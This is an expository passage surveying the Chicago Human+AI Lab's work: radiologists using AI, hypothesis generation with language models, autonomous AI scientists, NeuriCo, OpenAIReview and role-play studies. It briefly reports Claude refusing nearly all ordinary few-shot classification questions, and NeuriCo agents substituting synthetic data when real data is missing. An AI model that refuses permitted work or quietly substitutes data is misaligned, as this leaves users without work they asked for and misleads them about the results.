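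In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases. They gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and any suspicious areas it had outlined, and then made a final decision. At least 30 days later, they diagnosed 100 cases, half of them repeated from the first study. This time they saw the AI's prediction straight away. Before starting, they saw their own accuracy with and without the AI, and the AI's accuracy alone, and had to answer a question to show they had read this.

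| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 63.2% | – |
| Radiologist with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Vote of eight radiologists alone | 68.0% | – |
| Vote of eight radiologists with AI | 73.3% | 75.0% |

The AI helped radiologists, but they did worse with it than it did alone, as members of the public had in the earlier experiments. In the first study, the difference between radiologists using the AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant. Only 23 of the first 75 patients had significant cancer, so a radiologist who called every scan negative would have scored 69.3%, the same as the AI. The AI was still more useful than that approach because it found 19 of the 23 cancers. Radiologists working alone found 18 on average and raised more false alarms than the AI.

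Radiologists relied on the AI too little. In the first study, they initially disagreed with it on about 23 of the 75 cases and changed their minds in only a fifth of these. They were right 78.4% of the time when they switched, against 44.4% when they kept their original answer. The AI was right in 109 of the 181 total disagreements.

The second study did not solve this problem. Final agreement with the AI rose slightly, from 75.5% to 78.4%, but accuracy on the 50 repeated cases was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% before. Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and showed the AI's answer first in the same study, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, even though they had meanwhile learned how well it did. Several complained that it missed cancers in one part of the prostate,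 the transition zone. They may have given more weight to mistakes they had noticed than to an overall percentage.

The most hopeful result came when Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' decisions, made after seeing the AI's prediction, and broke ties using the radiologists' stated confidence. They did not test why this helped. It probably did because individual radiologists overrule the AI for different reasons, many of them bad, and a vote keeps only the objections that several of them share.

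The evidence for the vote is weak, however. In the first study, the vote was right on 55 of 75 cases and the AI on 52. Chen and colleagues report this difference as barely significant, but their calculation used random samples of 400 cases instead of 75, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the second study, the vote did slightly worse than the AI. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read each scan anyway.

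In her dissertation, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, Chen (2025) suggests a simpler strategy of diagnosing cancer only when the radiologist and the AI both detect it. Based on the published counts from the first study, applying this rule to the radiologists' initial diagnoses would have been right 73.7% of the time, which is better than either alone. But it would have found only 68% of the cancers, compared with 78% for the radiologists and 83% for the AI. The rule is therefore a poor choice if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

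Larger studies of prostate MRI have also found that readers do better with AI than without it, but that AI alone does better still. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, tested 61 readers from 17 countries on 360 scans. The AUROC, which is the probability that a patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a patient without it, was 0.882 for readers alone, 0.916 for readers with AI and 0.947 for AI alone. In the first Chicago study, the corresponding figures were 0.674, 0.701 and 0.730. Both teams used data from the same international project, so the studies are not fully independent.

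Twilt and colleagues also found that less experienced readers gained about three times as much as experts. In *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, a study of 646 men, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that less experienced doctors benefited most. Doctors in that study rarely abandoned a correct judgment to follow the AI when it was wrong. The Chicago radiologists behaved similarly in the first study, where following the AI corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 8. However, other work from 2026 found no significant improvement in readers' accuracy with AI.

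### Liu's and Chen's dissertations

Han Liu's 2024 dissertation combines his studies of out-of-distribution examples and similar cases with a third project, on teaching. Liu developed a method that selects a few concepts, such as a bird's beak shape, and a few pictures to teach someone to tell similar categories apart. He tested it on simulated learners, so how well it would teach people is still unknown.

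Chen finished a year later, in August 2025. Besides the theory of intuition and the prostate studies, her dissertation evaluates how well general-purpose models such as GPT-4o write reports on chest X-rays. They did poorly, mainly because they misread the images. When Chen gave them the correct findings, their reports improved considerably, but an older model trained specifically for the task still did better. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so the scores are dated. CLEAR, a method for checking such reports in detail, may be a more lasting contribution. It first checks whether a report identifies the right conditions, then whether it describes them correctly, including their severity, location and any changes.

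Tan advised both students, and Yuxin Chen and Chatterjee served on both committees. James Evans was also on Chacha Chen's committee. Yuxin Chen's individual contribution to the paper on similar cases is not recorded, but its invented insects came from a 2018 paper on machine teaching that he apparently led. Liu credits Yuxin Chen with introducing him to new research areas and helping him find collaborators, and Chatterjee with advice on designing AI help for radiologists. Chacha Chen writes that Vivian Lai helped her get started in human-centred AI, and describes Feng as a mentor. Neither graduate mentions a next position in the acknowledgements.

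Before he came to Chicago, Feng published a 2018 study with Jordan Boyd-Graber that evaluated explanations by having people play a quiz game together with a model. He left the lab for New York University and then moved to George Washington University, where he studies AI safety.

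## The turn to scientific discovery and the lab's present members, 2024 to 2026

The Chicago Human+AI Lab changed its focus while Han Liu and Chacha Chen were finishing their dissertations. In 2024, its GitHub page listed four areas of work: explanations, the design and evaluation of human-AI interaction, language and social dynamics, and how communities form and mix. By spring 2026, the lab had replaced these with three applications: governance and democratic processes, healthcare, and scientific discoveries. Its overall goal had not changed, but the page no longer mentioned explanations. The lab said the three applications were in random order, though four of the six most popular projects on the page were about science.

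### Generating hypotheses

One of the first projects in this direction used the hotel reviews again. The Boulder experiments had shown people which words suggested a fake review, but not why. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model read genuine and fake reviews and propose general statements about how they differ. This is an example of hypothesis generation, the use of a language model to propose testable statements that explain patterns in data. Yangqiaoyu Zhou worked with Haokun Liu (not the Han Liu of the earlier studies), Tejes Srivastava, Tan, and Hongyuan Mei of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. They presented the method, HypoGeniC, at a workshop in Miami that November.

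It works as follows:

1. The model reads a few labelled examples and writes some hypotheses, such as that genuine reviews are more likely to mention a wedding or a birthday.
2. It goes through further examples one at a time. For each, it makes a separate prediction with each of the highest-scoring hypotheses, and the program updates their scores.
3. If enough hypotheses give the wrong answer, the example joins a pool of failures.
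4. When the pool reaches ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses to explain them. The program then keeps the highest-scoring hypotheses, old or new, and empties the pool.

If the score were just accuracy, a good hypothesis that got its first few examples wrong might never get another chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown odds:

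$$r_i=\frac{c_i}{n_i}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

nᵢ is the number of examples on which the program has tested hypothesis i, cᵢ is how many of those the hypothesis got right, and t is the number of examples processed so far. The first term is the hypothesis's accuracy, and the second is a bonus, scaled by α, that shrinks as the program tests the hypothesis on more examples.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the program has processed 100 examples. Hypothesis A has been right on 70% of 80 tests, so it scores 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82. Hypothesis B has been right on 60% of only 10 tests, but its larger bonus gives it 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the program gives B priority for testing. If B is still at 60% after 20 more examples, its score falls to 0.80 and A moves ahead again.

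Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. One was an invented task in which the model had to discover that customers always buy shoes that match their shirt. The others were to spot fake hotel reviews, to pick which of two headlines got more clicks, and to pick which of two tweets got more retweets. The tweets came from a dataset that Tan had helped build at Cornell. Each task had up to 200 training examples and 300 test examples. They mainly compared the method with few-shot prompting, where the model sees three labelled examples and no hypotheses.

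| Model and method | Shoes | Hotel reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, few-shot | 75.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude 2.1, HypoGeniC | 100.0% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Mixtral, few-shot | 79.0% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Mixtral, HypoGeniC | 98.0% | 68.0% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 49.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HypoGeniC | 100.0% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% |

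The improvement on hotel reviews is substantial for Claude and Mixtral, but the results on the other real tasks are less convincing. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 24.9 percentage points on tweets and acknowledge that refusals inflate it. Claude refused nearly all the few-shot questions, and without Claude the average gain is 6.5 points. None of the gains on headlines was significant at the 95% level.

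The HypoGeniC figures are also the best from all the settings Zhou and colleagues tried, so they overstate the method's typical accuracy. When Claude used all 200 training examples and only its most accurate hypothesis, it got 67.3% on reviews and 57.7% on headlines, and the headline score was below its few-shot score. The simple classifier that Lai and Tan trained in 2018 got 87% on the same kind of hotel review, although it had far more training examples.

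Zhou and colleagues cared more about the hypotheses than the scores, and the evidence for the hypotheses is better. Those generated by GPT-3.5 gave the right answer on 57.3% of reviews when GPT-3.5 applied them and 75.3% when Claude did, so they contained information that another model could use. Some matched earlier research, such as the hypothesis that fake reviews are more emotional. Others, including the one about weddings, did not turn up in a literature search. These may be new discoveries, but nobody had yet tested them in a separate study.

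### Adding published research

HypoGeniC learns only from its examples, so it can pick up patterns peculiar to one dataset. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added published research as a second source. In its method, HypoRefine, a model summarises papers on the topic. Whenever HypoGeniC writes new hypotheses, the model revises them several times, alternating between the failed examples and the summaries. Haokun Liu and his co-authors also tried a simpler approach that takes half the hypotheses from the literature and half from the data. This keeps useful published ideas from being displaced by hypotheses that happen to fit the training data better.

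They tested both on five datasets, using examples from different sources than the training data. The best combination of literature and data was on average 3.37 points more accurate than HypoGeniC and 15.75 points more accurate than literature alone. But the best combination varied, so someone with a new problem would have to find out which one to use. When GPT-4o-mini was used to recognise stories written by a Llama model, HypoRefine was 55.3% accurate, compared with 81.7% for HypoGeniC and 83.0% for the half-and-half approach. Liu and colleagues suggest that revising the hypotheses to fit the literature made them worse because the literature on detecting AI text has few insights that a person could apply.

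They also gave the hypotheses to 60 participants recruited on Prolific. Some judged texts unaided, while others could consult three hypotheses. The hypotheses raised accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6% on hotel reviews and from 58.9% to 73.1% on AI-written stories, and both differences were statistically significant. Unlike in most of the lab's earlier experiments, participants never saw a prediction, so they couldn't improve by copying one. The rules for recognising AI text may not last. One was that people write more conversationally than AI, which describes GPT-4o-mini's stories in 2024 but could easily be wrong for a newer model.

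Liu and colleagues presented this work in Vienna in July 2025. By then Haokun Liu, Zhou, Tan and two others had released *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods.

### Tan's case against autonomous AI scientists

Proposing hypotheses is only one part of research, and by 2025 several companies and universities were trying to automate the whole process. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that these efforts rest on a misunderstanding of what limits science. Researchers already produce more papers than anyone can absorb, and have too little time, money and attention to pursue every promising idea. An AI that generates millions of papers makes this worse, because someone still has to find the good ones. Using AI to propose more biology experiments also doesn't make them cheaper to run in the lab.

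Tan therefore expects scientists to spend more of their time on selection (deciding what to pursue) and evaluation (checking whether the results are sound). He compares automating these tasks to taking a forklift to the gym, where it can bring more weights but shouldn't lift them for you.

Tan allows that AI may become good at some of these choices, but says that it can't be held accountable for them. His case for keeping people in charge could therefore hold even if AI had good judgement. It depends on whether accountability requires a person to make each decision or only to answer for a system that makes them, as the head of a large laboratory already answers for work they haven't checked line by line.

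By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. This counts against part of Tan's view, because software can check a formal proof, so much of the evaluation no longer needs a person. It counts less against his view of selection, because mathematicians had decided long before that those conjectures mattered. Fields that rely on experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a 2026 study of 619 scientific reasoning tasks, in which AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks. N. M. Anoop Krishnan worked on that study and also co-wrote Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, so the study and the paper are not independent support for Tan.

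### NeuriCo

Tan introduced hypogenic.ai in his post. Haokun Liu largely built the website, where researchers can rate and discuss ideas from people and from AI. The lab runs a weekly competition there. AI agents carry out the winning ideas, according to *EvoScientist* (2026).

The agent system is called NeuriCo, after Enrico Fermi. According to ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo* page, Haokun Liu and Tan wrote it. A user can supply as little as a title, a field and a hypothesis, such as that language models can tell causation from correlation. An agent running on Claude, Codex or Gemini then looks for relevant papers and datasets, designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. It can also write them up as a paper. If it finds no suitable data, it generates synthetic data so that the run can continue, but the results may then reveal little about the original question.

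*NeuriCo*, the lab's 2026 conference abstract, reports on its 180 runs over 20 weeks on more than 60 machine-learning ideas. The agents were good at summarising literature and preparing data, and they honestly reported when experiments found nothing, but "they cannot judge research quality". The abstract gives no success rate or comparison with human researchers, and the finding about judgment agrees with what Tan had already argued, but it is still a notable admission from people promoting the system.

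Another project, Agent4Science, seems to take the opposite approach. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes it as a social network where AI agents share papers, review each other's work and debate, while people configure and watch them. If agents can't judge research quality, their reviews of each other may not help. The institute reports no evaluation of the platform.

### OpenAIReview

The lab has put more effort into testing its tool for reviewing papers. Tan (2026) explains the motivation in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, where he describes a "review death spiral". Overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, so weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages authors to submit more of them. AI speeds this up by making papers easier to write. Tan wants AI to help authors improve their papers, but is wary of letting it decide which to accept.

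OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages and checks each against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol on page 20 no longer means what it did on page 3. At the end, it merges comments about the same problem.

In a first test, Tan compared OpenAIReview with Refine, a commercial tool that had made 52 comments on four papers. The UChicago Data Science Institute reports that OpenAIReview covered 87% of the locations Refine had flagged. But it made 247 comments, about 62 per paper, and raised the same issues as only 44% of Refine's comments. In a version with 68 comments, that share fell to 25%.

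In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger evaluation. They inserted errors such as altered equations, false claims and faulty reasoning into papers from eight fields. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. This is good evidence that the step-by-step approach helps. Pooling comments from six models raised the share found to 83.3%.

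They also checked whether worse papers got more comments. In pairs of one strong and one weak conference paper, OpenAIReview made more comments on the weak one 83% of the time. This result is less impressive because the pairs came from opposite extremes, such as highly cited papers and rejected ones that never appeared elsewhere. A single prompt to a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 80% with far fewer comments.

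False alarms are OpenAIReview's main weakness. The public version produced 1,360 reviews, and about 59% of users' votes on its comments were positive. Most complaints were about false positives and nitpicking. The developers of a rival tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, had scientists judge individual comments. OpenAIReview's precision was 57.6%, against 95.5% for CMU Paper Reviewer, which makes about a quarter as many comments. The developers have an interest in the result, but it fits what OpenAIReview's users reported.

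Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested other AI systems on them. The best system found 71%, close to OpenAIReview's rate. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

### A dead person's knowledge

Some of the lab's recent work is about language models themselves. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines how models respond when parts of a request conflict, as when someone asks for a drawing of a unicorn with two horns. Its main example is role play, such as whether a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, should know who the 41st US president was.

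Xiaoyan Bai and her co-authors chose 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They told four models to play each figure and asked who the nth president was, or who was president in a given year within 30 years of the figure's death. They expected the models, by default, to answer questions about events before the death and decline questions about later ones. They acknowledged that some users might prefer a character who knows everything.

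The models seldom declined to answer questions about events after the character's death. Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano almost always answered. Llama often both declined and answered. In its reply as Marie Curie, the character didn't know who the 46th president was, then asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. When the questions specified a year, Claude became gradually more likely to decline as the date moved past the character's death, with no sharp change at the death.

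The prompt probably contributed to this, because its instruction to "only output the answer to the questions" discourages models from replying that the character couldn't know.

More strangely, role play made the models less accurate. All four got every question right without a role. When they played a character, accuracy on the questions they answered fell by about eight percentage points for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly for Claude. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living people, so the character's death can't fully explain the drop.

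Bai and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified whether a person was dead with nearly 100% accuracy when Llama was asked for facts about them, but only about 85% when Llama was playing them. When asked directly, Llama correctly said that the person was dead every time without a role and 88.9% of the time with one. The probes also did poorly at identifying whether the person was alive in years close to their death, which fits the gradual change in answers.

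Bai and colleagues conclude that role play disrupts how a model represents time. The probes support this for Llama, though a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The researchers made the models more consistent by specifying the desired behaviour in more detail. It is hard to know how far the loss of accuracy extends, because the main questions were all about US presidents and three of the four models were small.

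### Radiologists using AI at work

Tan has also continued to study doctors, now with two economists, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale and Alexander Zentefis of Santa Clara University. The lab's prostate study had observed eight radiologists in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue and highlights the area of concern.

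The data cover 117,063 scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year but only 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. The study can't distinguish these because it measures agreement without an independent diagnosis to show who was right. Radiologists continued to differ widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none.

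The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours and patient deaths did not noticeably change, even though the number of scans rose by 16%. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI made the work more efficient. But because the total rose by only 16%, fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans each month, so some of the apparent gain may come from how the hospitals divided up the work. The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the tool to estimate the AI's own effect.

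### The lab's people in 2026

Tan is still an associate professor and is faculty co-director of Novel Intelligence, a research initiative of the Data Science Institute. Official records of his current students are incomplete. The University of Chicago lists Bai as a doctoral student under Tan and a member of the lab. She studied computer science at the University of Michigan, where she worked in Rada Mihalcea's language-processing group.

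Qirun Dai finished a bachelor's degree at Fudan University in 2025, then started a doctorate with Tan. Dai works on the reasoning and creativity of language models and also collaborates with Hao Peng at the University of Illinois. Dai's student profile at the University of Chicago lists the "C&I group", short for Communication and Intelligence, and does not mention the lab. Tan published his post about AI scientists on this group's blog. He appears to lead the group with Ari Holtzman, whom he thanks in the post, but the student profile does not name its leaders. The group seems to overlap with the lab rather than replace it, since both the university and the lab were still using the lab's name in 2026.

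For others, the best evidence of membership is their recent work. Haokun Liu built much of the lab's software for scientists, and Dang Nguyen, with a Chicago affiliation, was lead author on the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAIReview. Yangqiaoyu Zhou was in Chicago for both papers on generating hypotheses but may have graduated since. Mourad Heddaya and Karen Zhou have also written papers with Tan, but their current status is equally unclear. Chao-Chun Hsu, who had followed Tan from Boulder, was still contributing in March 2026, when Tan thanked him for a version of OpenAIReview that runs inside Claude Code. The lab was advertising for postdocs that spring, but it is unclear whether it had any then.
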